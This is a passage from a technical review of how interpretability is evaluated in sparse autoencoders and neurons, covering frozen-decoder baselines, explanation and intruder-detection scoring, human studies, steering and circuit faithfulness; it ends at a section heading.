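Of the baselines, the soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training on editing and explained variance. Its mean explanation score is also close, at 0.88 in the body of the paper. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions are too close to random to represent the network's features. They calculate that, for a given feature, the probability that any of the 73,728 decoder vectors starts near enough to reach the feature's exact direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

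But a latent doesn't have to point exactly at a feature to depend on it. The following calculation is not in the paper. Let r be a latent's random start and f a feature direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The constraint allows the decoder direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6f,

because its cosine with r is 0.8 and its length is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. Its cosine with the feature is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given feature is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Even the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. A soft-frozen direction can therefore be nearly 30 times closer to a feature than a typical random one.

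Suppose an activation vector has length 10 and contains the feature at strength 3. Reading along d gives about 0.6 · 3 = 1.8 from the feature, while the random part typically adds or subtracts about 0.8 · 10/48, or 0.17, so the reading clearly shows whether the feature is present. The encoder is also unconstrained, so it can read along f directly.

Korznikov and colleagues tested stricter limits on a BatchTopK SAE. The table adds the largest learned component each limit allows. Its last row is for a completely frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

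| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

They interpret the first four rows as evidence that probing and editing barely respond to the constraint, but the last row suggests otherwise for editing. Going from no limit to a minimum cosine of 0.95 lowers the editing score by 0.04, and removing the remaining freedom lowers it by another 0.12. Explained variance falls by 0.16 and then 0.26. The small movements that the soft-frozen decoder allows evidently account for much of the benefit of training the decoder. Probing doesn't get worse in the last row, as we would expect of a score that uses only the encoder.

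Under the constraint, a single latent that writes along d can account for at most 0.6², or 36%, of the squared size of its feature, because part of the latent's direction stays random. The soft-frozen SAE explains 79% of the variance, which suggests that several latents combine to represent one feature and their random parts partly cancel. This fits the suggestion that the encoder learns to select useful combinations from a nearly fixed set of directions, though Korznikov and colleagues say they have not confirmed the mechanism.

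One could object that SAEs were never meant to have one latent per feature, and that groups of latents matter instead. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and steer latents one at a time. They add that when probes use five latents, the best baseline trails full training by only 3% to 8%. But that figure is for the best of several baselines. On the same test, the soft-frozen BatchTopK decoder at layer 12 loses over a third of the fully trained SAE's advantage over chance, a larger share than it loses with one latent.

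### Random encoders that still get good explanations

The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for explanation scores because it is the only one that randomises the directions the latents read. About 30% of its BatchTopK latents score above 0.7. Even if those all scored 1 and the rest scored 0.7, the mean would be about 0.79, which is 0.11 below the fully trained SAE's 0.90. Learning these directions therefore makes latents easier to explain.

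It is still surprising that so many random directions do well, since the untrained top-k SAE of Paulo and colleagues scored close to chance. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Untrained top-k SAE | Frozen encoder (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parts | None | Thresholds and decoder |
| Language model | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
| Average firing rate | 0.04% | 0.22% |
| Explainer and scorer | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
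| Passages shown to the explainer | 40 | Up to 15, with the highest activations |
| Test passages | 100 activating, 100 random | 50 activating, 50 random |
| Reported result | Median and quartiles | Share of latents above 0.7 |

The choice of summary statistic exaggerates the contrast, because a group in which 30% of latents score above 0.7 could still have a median near chance. But it can't explain the whole contrast. On detection, the more similar of the two tests, three quarters of the untrained SAE's latents score 0.59 or less. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents score above 0.7. Luck in the scoring is also an unlikely cause, since a useless explanation tested on 100 passages would have to score four standard errors above 0.5 to reach 0.7.

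The trained thresholds are a plausible reason. In the untrained SAE, latents whose directions are close to a component shared by most activation vectors may fire on many tokens. In the SAE with a frozen encoder, training can raise the threshold of such a latent so that it fires only when its reading is unusually high for that direction. The experiments with random directions in BERT showed that the texts with the highest readings along an arbitrary direction often share a theme.

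Choosing examples from the top of the activation range may also help, because it makes such a theme easier for the explainer to spot, although the explanation will fail on weaker activations if they lack the theme. Korznikov and colleagues include activating passages of varying strength in the test, but the test would be easier if their sample had more strong activations than Paulo and colleagues' did. The choice of scorer probably matters less. GPT-4o mini would have to be much better than Llama 70B at applying explanations to account for the difference, and no explanation helps a scorer much if the unit has no pattern.

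Scoring both dictionaries with the same pipeline would show how much of the score comes from the procedure. Adding only the trained thresholds to the untrained SAE would then isolate their effect.

Korznikov and colleagues also inspected examples of the best-scoring latents of the soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder by eye. They found some for future events and deadlines, for measurements, and for words that describe kindness. These examples show that abstract latents can occur in partly random dictionaries, but not how common they are. In a separate experiment on CLIP, a model of images and text, they compared pretrained SAEs with SAEs whose weights were entirely random. In two of the four layers, some trained latents responded to clearer visual concepts than the random ones did. In the other two layers, many of the trained latents were ambiguous as well.

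### How reliable the small gaps are

A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between a baseline and a trained SAE may be too small to interpret. Chanin repeatedly evaluated the same SAE with different random seeds to measure how large a difference between two single evaluations must be to be reliable. The threshold was 0.016 for SAEBench's automated interpretability test, 0.035 for one-latent probing and 0.004 for the RAVEL score.

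Korznikov and colleagues ran the interpretability comparison once, on 200 latents per dictionary, whereas SAEBench uses 1,000. If the noise came only from the draw of latents, the threshold at that sample size would be about 0.036. The difference between 0.88 and 0.90 is well below that, so the experiment can't show either that full training improves explanations over the soft-frozen version or that the two are equal. The gap of at least 0.11 for the frozen encoder is much too large to attribute to this noise.

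Retraining the SAE adds far more noise to the editing score than repeating the evaluation does. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE's score has a standard deviation of 0.049 across the three runs, compared with 0.001 when Chanin evaluated one SAE repeatedly. The soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.008 is therefore too small to show that it edits better.

Chanin's audit also supports the complaint that probing is too easy. On synthetic data, a classifier given 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for nearly all trained SAEs, even though the SAEs varied widely in how closely their directions matched the true ones. Probing scores did tend to rise with the quality of the match, so they carry some information about it. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of five and can reliably detect a difference of 0.004 with one latent. Running the frozen baselines on it would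 show much more clearly what they lose.

Other work supports part of the lazy-training idea. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the decoder directions of SAEs trained from different random starts. When compute is limited, reconstruction can seem to have converged while decoder similarity is still within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries. Good reconstruction is then weak evidence that another run would find the same directions. This doesn't show that the directions in either run are meaningless, and longer training might bring them closer together.

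*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also accepts that high scores can arise with little change in the dictionary's directions. It adds that every baseline keeps some trained parts, so the results limit what the scores can show about learned directions but don't show that dictionary learning fails. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their paper as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. They recommend running all three baselines alongside any new SAE architecture and looking at the gap on each measure separately.

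They did not test transcoders and don't claim the gaps would be the same with transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* argues that transcoders recover features better than SAEs because they have to reproduce an MLP's behaviour, which rules out some solutions that are good enough for reconstruction. If that is right, freezing a transcoder's directions should hurt performance more than freezing an SAE's. But a transcoder with a frozen encoder could still learn to combine thousands of random nonlinear units into a fair approximation of the MLP, and its explanation scores might hold up better or worse than its accuracy.

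## Human judgements and scores that need no written explanation

A unit can get a low explanation score because its pattern is hard to put into words, or because the scorer misapplies a good explanation. Researchers can avoid both problems by showing a judge the examples themselves. If latents still score higher than neurons on such a test, the written explanations can't be the only reason for the difference.

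### Finding the odd passage out

Paulo and Belrose use a task called intruder detection. The judge, a person or a language model, sees five passages of 32 tokens each. The latent being scored fires in four of them, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Highlighting shows the tokens where the latent fires and, in the intruder, a similar number of random tokens. The latent's score is the share of trials in which the judge picks the intruder, so guessing would score 20% on average. In each trial, the four activating passages come from one randomly chosen decile of the latent's activations, so the score covers weak activations as well as strong ones.

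People averaged 65% on 56 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the latents in much the same order (a Spearman correlation of 0.85), though people mostly did better than Claude. The agreement is closer than the 0.69 between fuzzing and human ratings, but in that comparison the people and the scorer had different tasks.

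The human participants were Paulo and Belrose themselves. They agreed well with each other (a correlation of 0.87 on 40 latents, with only three to five trials each), but people who hadn't designed the task might do worse.

Scoring latents without a written explanation partly changes which ones look interpretable. On the same 56 latents, human intruder scores correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores, both of which depend on an explanation. The correlation with fuzzing is probably higher because fuzzing, like the intruder task, marks the active tokens.

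The study supports using a language model in place of people, but it can't rank latents against neurons or random directions because all 56 units were SAE latents.

A good intruder score also doesn't prove that a unit responds to only one thing. Suppose a unit responds equally often to two unrelated topics, and the judge picks the passage that shares its topic with no other, guessing if there are several. Half the time, the four activating passages split three to one. The odd one and the intruder then each have a topic of their own, and the judge is right in half of these trials. Otherwise the four passages form two pairs or all share a topic, so only the intruder has a topic of its own and the judge is right. The expected score is ½ + ½ · ½ = 75%, which is above the human average for real latents. A unit with three equally common topics would get 56%. Intruder detection could therefore give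 a neuron with two meanings a much better score than a test that needs a single description.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper version without a large model, called example embedding scoring. A model with 22 million parameters turns each passage into a vector. For a new passage q, the method computes

Δ(q) = (1/N) [Σ cos(q, eᵢ⁺) − Σ cos(q, eᵢ⁻)],

where the e⁺ are N passages that activate the latent and the e⁻ are N that don't. This value should be higher when q activates the latent, and the AUROC measures how reliably it is. Most results were close to the 0.5 of guessing, and only the highest decile reached 0.64 to 0.70. The scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human intruder scores. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model compares whole passages and doesn't understand the marks, so a low score may reflect the model's limits more than the latent's.

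### What the marks reveal

A judge that reads no explanation can still take shortcuts. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied intruder detection to a model that predicts protein structure. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and each example shown to the judge had marks on the amino acids where the latent fires. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the intruder in 34.3% of 5,640 trials. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were marked found it in 36.3%. A latent passed if the judge found the intruder in at least 50% of its trials. Seventeen of the 141 latents passed with Claude as the judge, and 16 of those also passed with the rule.

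This judge's scores mostly reflect whether a latent keeps firing on the same amino acid. That is a real pattern, but the test gives little evidence that the judge recognised anything about the protein's structure or function. The prompt may have encouraged this shortcut by instructing Claude to start from the identity of the amino acids. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders marked on the same amino acids as the other examples.

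The text version could have a similar problem. The intruder's marks fall on random tokens, which may look arbitrary whatever the other four passages have in common. Latents that fire on a single word would also be very easy, as they are under fuzzing. Testing a rule that uses only the marked words would show how much of the 65% depends on context.

Scores also depend on settings unrelated to the unit. When Jedryszek and Crook limited Claude's answers to 16 tokens, it scored 17% on 20 control units that each stood for one amino acid. With a limit of 512, it scored 97%. The 16-token limit would have made even these simple units look uninterpretable.

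### Neurons and dictionary elements in front of 481 people

Few studies ask people to compare bases directly. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, in which one of the researchers behind *Towards Monosemanticity* rated 162 units, some neurons and some SAE latents. The researcher saw examples from the whole activation range and found the latents substantially more interpretable than the neurons. But one person's ratings can't show whether other people would agree.

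Colin and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with images, collecting 16,835 responses from 481 people. They studied 80 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they learned a dictionary element, a direction that combines several neurons. The neurons' activations came after a ReLU, so this is a test of a privileged basis. Each participant saw only neurons or only dictionary elements.

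In each trial, the participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activate the unit and nine contrasting images on the left. Two new images appeared in the middle, and the participant chose the one that belonged with the images on the right. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: original task | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
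| II: matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III: matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about 1.5 percentage points either way, and the difference is statistically significant in all three experiments.

Experiment II deals with a flaw in the original task, which other researchers had used before. Suppose a unit detects fish scales. The images on the right will mostly show fish, while those on the left might show dogs. A participant can then choose the new image of a fish without noticing the scales, or reject the new image of a dog because the unit clearly doesn't detect dogs. To prevent this, Colin and colleagues chose contrasting images from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from broader categories when there were too few. They found matches for all but one unit, which they excluded.

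With the control, the dictionary's lead on ResNet50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points, whereas it should have shrunk if this shortcut had produced it. However, Colin and colleagues looked through the trials by hand and think the control only partly solved the problem.

Many of the same researchers measured how often people can choose correctly by elimination in the original task (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*). They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which contain almost no information about what it detects. People still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. An earlier study had reported a higher score for ResNet50 than for ViT-B/32 (83% against 80%), but the order reverses when each model's baseline is subtracted from its score. Neurons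 and dictionary elements may also have different baselines, which the same control could measure.

The choice of basis also affects how networks compare. ResNet50 scored significantly higher than VGG16 with dictionary elements, but there was no significant difference with neurons. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50, because its dictionary elements are spread over more neurons.

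They also report that the advantage of dictionary elements grows in deeper layers. In both networks, accuracy rose with depth for dictionary elements (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38) but not significantly for neurons (0.09 and 0.24). This is weak evidence that the gap grows, because the two correlations differ by only about one standard error for VGG16 and about 1.7 for ResNet50, if we treat the units as independent. In Pythia-70M, the advantage of SAE latents shrank with depth.

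### One element out of ten

The result depends on how the researchers chose the dictionary elements. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activate it most and collected the whole layer's activations on those images in a matrix A. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates A as

A ≈ ZDᵀ, with no negative entries in Z or D.

The ten columns of D are the dictionary elements, and each row of Z gives their strengths on one image. The researchers kept the element that was strongest on the most images. With ten elements and 300 images, that must have been at least 30 images. They then ranked the neuron's 2,500 most activating and 400 least activating images along this element to find examples for the participants.

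Colin and colleagues considered two other ways to choose a dictionary element. A random element might have captured only noise, which would have biased the comparison against the dictionary. Choosing the element most important to the network's predictions would have biased it against the neurons, which weren't chosen for importance. Picking the most frequent element avoids both problems, but it still involves a selection step for the dictionary that wasn't applied to the neurons.

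Suppose a neuron's top 300 images show 150 fish, 90 fences and 60 roof tiles. The factorisation may find an element for each, and the selection rule keeps the one for fish. Participants then see only fish for the element, but all three kinds of image for the neuron. We would expect this if the neuron mixes several features, which is the hypothesis the researchers wanted to test. But the top images of a random direction could also contain several groups, and the same steps might find a coherent element there too.

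To give neurons an equal choice, one could put the activations of all the neurons in the layer on a common scale, then pick the neuron that is most often the strongest on the same 300 images. Another useful control would start from random directions and fit ten elements to the top images of each. If those elements also scored 85%, the factorisation and the selection would explain the result, and starting the search from a neuron wouldn't matter.

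The experiment shows that the images that activate a neuron most strongly often include a subset that people find more coherent, and that a simple method can find this subset. Colin and colleagues leave to future work dictionaries fitted to a whole layer, so the result doesn't directly carry over to SAEs.

### Comparing the top images automatically

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the human judge with an interpretability index, the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most. Another image network computes the similarity. The index predicted human choices moderately well for early layers of ResNet50 (an AUROC of up to 0.71) but less well for later ones, so they focused on an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on small images in ten classes.

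The study compared the layer's 256 neurons with directions from several methods. K-means, which sorts activation vectors into groups and uses the centre of each group as a direction, did best. Its mean index was −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE (higher is better, and the units are arbitrary). That SAE also scored higher than the neurons. K-means did about equally well with 128, 256 or 512 groups, so the improvement doesn't require more directions than neurons.

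This doesn't show that K-means finds the network's features better than an SAE does. K-means groups images with similar activation vectors, and the index is higher for units whose top images are similar, which favors K-means. The SAE was also an early design.

Klindt and colleagues repeated the comparison on an untrained network and found that the clusters already scored higher than the neurons. As with the random language models, the gap alone is therefore not evidence of learned structure. But training did change the best predictor of which images activate a unit, from colour to the image's class. In the trained network, the clusters' lead was largest when similarity was measured by colour and smaller when it was measured by class, so the size of the gap also depends on the measure of similarity.

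### Scores that favour silent units

A score can avoid picking top examples by using every image and giving more weight to those with stronger activations. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, define the monosemanticity score of a unit as

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ,

where sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m, and the sums run over all pairs of different images. The unit's activations a are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. In CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01 in every layer tested, while the best SAE latent scored at least 0.57, even when the SAE had no more latents than the layer had neurons. At that size, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the neurons.

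In 1,000 questions, participants compared two sets of images and chose the one that seemed more focused on a single concept. The majority choice matched the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement rose from 57% for pairs with nearly equal scores to 100% for those with the largest differences.

The rescaling is a serious problem for neurons, though. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on cats, which make up 1% of the images, −1 on a single odd image, and 0 on everything else. Rescaling leaves the cats at 1, moves the odd image to 0 and raises everything else to 0.5. Two cats have a similarity of 1, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. The neuron clearly detects cats, but its score is

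0.01² / (0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0.5)² ≈ 0.0004,

because the huge number of unrelated pairs outweighs the few pairs of cats. Without the odd image, the rescaled activation would be 0 on everything except cats and the score would be 1, even though the neuron responds to cats in exactly the same way.

Original neurons take both positive and negative values, so many ordinary images will be near the middle of the rescaled range. SAE latents avoid this problem because they are 0 on most images. The best neuron gets the same 0.01 across layers and in three other image models, which suggests that the score mostly reflects the average similarity of all images. Scoring sparsified neurons would show how much of the gap remains.

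Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare SAEs with their base models on text that already has labels, such as news articles on four topics. For each unit, they estimate the distribution of its activations within each class, f₁ to fₖ, and measure how different these distributions are:

D = √(JSD / log₂ k), with JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ).

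M is the average of the k distributions, and H is entropy. D is 0 if the unit's distribution is the same for every class and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The layer's separability score is the average of D over its units. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Labels | Base model | SAE with 16,000 latents | SAE with 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
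| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAEs score higher on all five datasets, but one scoring rule favours units that rarely fire. A unit automatically scores 1 if all its activations come from one class, so a latent that fires on a single article scores 1 whatever made it fire. Suppose 40% of the latents for news topics scored 1 for this reason and the rest averaged 0.366, the same as the base model's units. The overall average would be 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 0.366 = 0.62, close to the smaller SAE's actual score. The share of latents that automatically score 1 would show whether the rule matters in practice.

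Separability also differs from interpretability in the usual sense. A latent that fires on every comma is easy to understand, but it would score close to 0 on news topics because commas are common in all of them. A latent could also respond to all four topics and still score high, if it fired at a distinct strength for each.

Sparsity seems to raise the score, though not always. An SAE with 16,000 latents scored lower on every dataset when 285 latents were active instead of 116. But in a 2025 version of the paper, Fereidouni and colleagues also used two collections of film reviews, and the score fell by 18% on one when the number of active latents dropped from 116 to 55, and by 11.5% on the other when it dropped from 48 to 15.

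Both comparisons also use weak baselines. The "neurons" in Gemma are coordinates of the hidden state, and most of those in CLIP are coordinates of the residual stream. The architecture doesn't privilege either basis, so the low scores provide little evidence about neurons inside an MLP.

### The choice of examples remains

Learned directions beat neurons or coordinates in all of these comparisons, so their advantage doesn't depend entirely on written explanations. The best evidence comes from the image classifiers, where people judged a privileged neuron basis, although selection favoured the learned directions. The human evidence for language models is much more limited, consisting mainly of one person's ratings of 162 units. A small blind test by Dunefsky and colleagues found no clear difference between transcoder and SAE latents.

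Another weakness of these ratings is that people can feel they understand a unit when they don't. Colin and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe SAE latents from six vision models and say how confident they were. In a separate task, people clicked where they expected a latent to fire in a new image. Latents from DINOv2 received the highest average confidence but the lowest accuracy in the clicking task. People were much more accurate with models whose latents fire on small parts of an image, so sparsity within an image may make units easier to judge, just as a low firing rate can in text.

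Without an explanation, the examples matter even more, since the judge has nothing else to go on. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, human accuracy was 78% on the strongest activations, 13 points above the average. In another version, all five passages activate the same latent, but one comes from a different activation decile. If a latent detected one thing, present or absent, the deciles should look alike and the judge should score about 20%, which is chance. Llama 70B found the odd passage 51% of the time when it came from the lowest decile and the other four came from the highest. When four came from low deciles and one from a high decile, it scored only around 13%, so a latent's weak activations evidently differ from its strong ones.

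Colin and colleagues' comparison of neurons and dictionary elements drew each neuron's nine strongly activating images from its top 150 out of 50,000. Even an arbitrary direction can look meaningful in this part of the range, so the test may make both bases look more interpretable than they are. In one layer, Klindt and colleagues tested neurons and clusters with images from different parts of the activation range. As they moved from extreme activations towards the middle, their automated judge became less accurate for both, so the choice of examples affected how interpretable the units looked, but the clusters still scored higher than the neurons.

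## Tests by intervention and by circuit

Intruder detection and the other tests without written explanations still measure only when a unit fires, and they don't show whether the network uses it. Let m be some quantity in the network's output, such as its score for "are" as the next word minus its score for "is". If a unit's activation a changes by a small amount Δa, the output changes by roughly

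Δm ≈ Δa · ∂m/∂a,

where ∂m/∂a is how strongly m responds to the unit. A unit that fires on every semicolon is easy to describe, but if later layers ignore it, ∂m/∂a is always 0 and the unit plays no part in the computation.

Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation, although the texts in which it fires are hard to characterise. Its detection score is only 0.6.

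Causal tests change a unit's activation and measure how the network's behaviour changes. They can disagree with other tests. For example, dictionaries with frozen decoders did well on probing but lost most of their advantage on editing. Some causal tests can compare bases without an explainer or scorer. But the researcher must still choose which units to change and by how much, and these choices can also favour one basis.

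### Swapping the activations of neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reported an early causal test of GPT-4's written explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers first took 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. These neurons fired on only 64% of the test phrases that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the phrases that made them fire fitted the explanations. Within this group, explanations with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

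For the causal test, the researchers used prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is". They recorded a neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is" and inserted it while the model processed the prompt about 2023. If the neuron encodes the year, the model should answer 2001. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changes as predicted.

They swapped a growing share of each layer's neurons, choosing them by GPT-4's explanations and scores, at random, or by how selectively the neurons fired on the relevant words. On most tasks, the neurons chosen through explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Those chosen by activation had far more. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

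The paper takes this as evidence against individual neurons as the unit of analysis, partly because no single neuron was enough to change the model's answers. But the explanations' poor result can't come from the basis alone, because all three methods chose from the same neurons and one of the other two found neurons that mattered. That method did have the advantage of using activations on the test prompts themselves.

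### Describing what a latent does

Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring for latents like the one for reputation. The explainer sees ten prompts and the tokens that become more likely when the latent is amplified, and describes the effect. The researchers then let the model continue 30 other prompts, with and without the intervention, for up to eight tokens. A scorer reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the explanation. The score is

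S = E[log p(e | t′)] − E[log p(e | t)],

where e is the explanation, t is an ordinary continuation, t′ is one written under the intervention, and E is the average over prompts and continuations. Suppose the explanation has an average log-probability of −9 after ordinary text and −7 after altered text. The score is then 2, which corresponds to the explanation becoming about seven times as likely.

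A strong enough intervention can make almost any unit score well. If a large push along a random direction makes the model repeat one word, "repeats that word" is a clear and accurate explanation. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare units only at the same intervention strength, which they define as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after:

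σ = E[Σ p(v) log(p(v) / p′(v))],

where the sum runs over all tokens v, p is the original distribution and p′ is the altered one. If two tokens are equally likely at first and the intervention changes their probabilities to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. For each latent, they adjusted the size of the push until the divergence was close to a target value.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE latents scored higher than latents from an SAE with random directions, especially under stronger interventions. They also scored higher than the same latents with shuffled explanations. Latents in later layers tended to have clearer effects, but the effects of random latents remained uninterpretable even in those layers. The explainer, the scorer and the size of the effect were the same for learned and random latents, so the learned directions must contribute to the higher scores. The experiment didn't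 include neurons, but the same test could compare them with latents, because an MLP neuron also adds a fixed vector to the layer's output.

Intervention scores in layer 32 had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Discarding every latent with a low fuzzing score would therefore remove some whose effects are easy to describe. The correlation was weaker in early layers, where all intervention scores were low, and in the final layer.

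### Explanation scores and steering

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared whole SAEs instead of individual latents. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They measured each SAE's average explanation score with SAEBench, then tested how well its latents could steer the model.

To steer, they added a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream while the model answered an instruction. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the latent's concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

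3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

so an answer that fails completely on one of the three gets 0.

The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between explanation and steering scores was 0.30. Kendall's τ is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores order the same way minus the share they order differently, so 0.30 means that the SAE with the better explanation score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active latents per token. For SAEs with about 520 or 820 active latents, it was slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero.

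Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This more than doubled the average steering score on all three models. The percentage improvement was almost uncorrelated with an SAE's explanation score (τ = −0.07). They interpret this as a wider gap between interpretability and usefulness among latents that steer well.

But the improvement in an SAE's steering score is a poor measure of how well it steers afterwards. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second steers better both before and after selection, but the first has twice the percentage gain. Correlating explanation scores with the final steering scores would test the paper's interpretation more directly.

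The positive correlation in this study is compatible with the negative one Paulo and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues tested whether a latent's effect matches a description of the text it fires on, whereas intervention scoring uses a description of the effect itself. A latent that fires on medical text and makes the model write lists would do badly on Wang and colleagues' test but could do well on intervention scoring.

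### Measuring a circuit

Most behaviour depends on many units working together. A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that accounts for a particular behaviour. If one basis needs far fewer units than another to account for the same behaviour, it describes that part of the computation more compactly. This comparison doesn't require written explanations.

Arora and colleagues used it to test whether circuits made of neurons have to be larger than circuits made of SAE latents. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. For example, Llama 3.1 8B should give "have" a higher score than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Their measure m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one.

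To test a circuit C, they let its units work normally and fixed every other unit at its average activation. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(M) is the result for the full model and m(∅) is the result with all units fixed. They also did the opposite, fixing the units in the circuit and letting all the others, written C̄, work normally:

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

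A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. Suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with everything fixed. If the circuit alone gives 4.6 and the rest of the model alone gives 1.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

Both measures are necessary because a model may have a backup mechanism. If two separate groups of neurons can each determine the verb, either group alone could have a faithfulness of 1. But removing one would leave the other working, so completeness would also be close to 1.

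### Two changes to the neuron baseline

There are too many possible circuits to test them all. Arora and colleagues gave each unit an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to m, and kept the highest-scoring units. They chose these units using 300 sentence pairs per template and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs.

They first used integrated gradients, an attribution method common in earlier work. It multiplies the difference in a unit's activation between the singular and plural versions of a sentence by the average gradient of m between those two values. With this method, circuits of MLP activations (read before the MLP's second matrix) were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs (read after it).

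Arora and colleagues attribute this to the privileged basis of the activations. Suppose only one neuron distinguishes singular from plural. Before the second matrix, the difference appears in one of 14,336 coordinates. The matrix then usually spreads it across all 4,096 output coordinates, so a circuit of output coordinates may need many of them to represent what one neuron represented. An SAE trained on the output can avoid this because its latents can have any direction.

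Using MLP activations closed much of the gap between neurons and SAE latents, but the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger. Arora and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models, with RelP. RelP calculates one gradient instead of averaging several, and it treats parts of the model's nonlinear operations as constants. For example, Llama's MLPs use a function that multiplies x by σ(x), and RelP holds σ(x) fixed.

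RelP also halves the gradient where the MLP multiplies two values that both depend on its input. For example, if the values are 2x and 3x, their product is 6x², which equals 6 at x = 1. The gradient there is 12, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives 12, twice the actual product. Halving the gradient corrects this to 6.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron once for each token position where it appears. This closed the remaining gap with SAE latents. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and didn't help those on the residual stream. The advantage of one basis over another therefore depended on the attribution method, so the effects of basis and procedure were not simply additive in this case.

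Earlier circuit studies usually used MLP outputs and integrated gradients, and both choices made neurons look worse. A comparison with "neurons" should therefore specify where in the MLP they are measured and use an attribution method that works well for both bases.

On Gemma 2 2B and 9B, circuits of MLP activations were again far smaller than those of MLP outputs and competitive with those of SAE latents. But subject-verb agreement is a narrow task with four sentence templates, so parity there doesn't establish parity on other tasks. A circuit with few neurons can also have a huge number of connections. When Arora and colleagues chose connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness just above 80%.

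### Replacing the MLP on ordinary text

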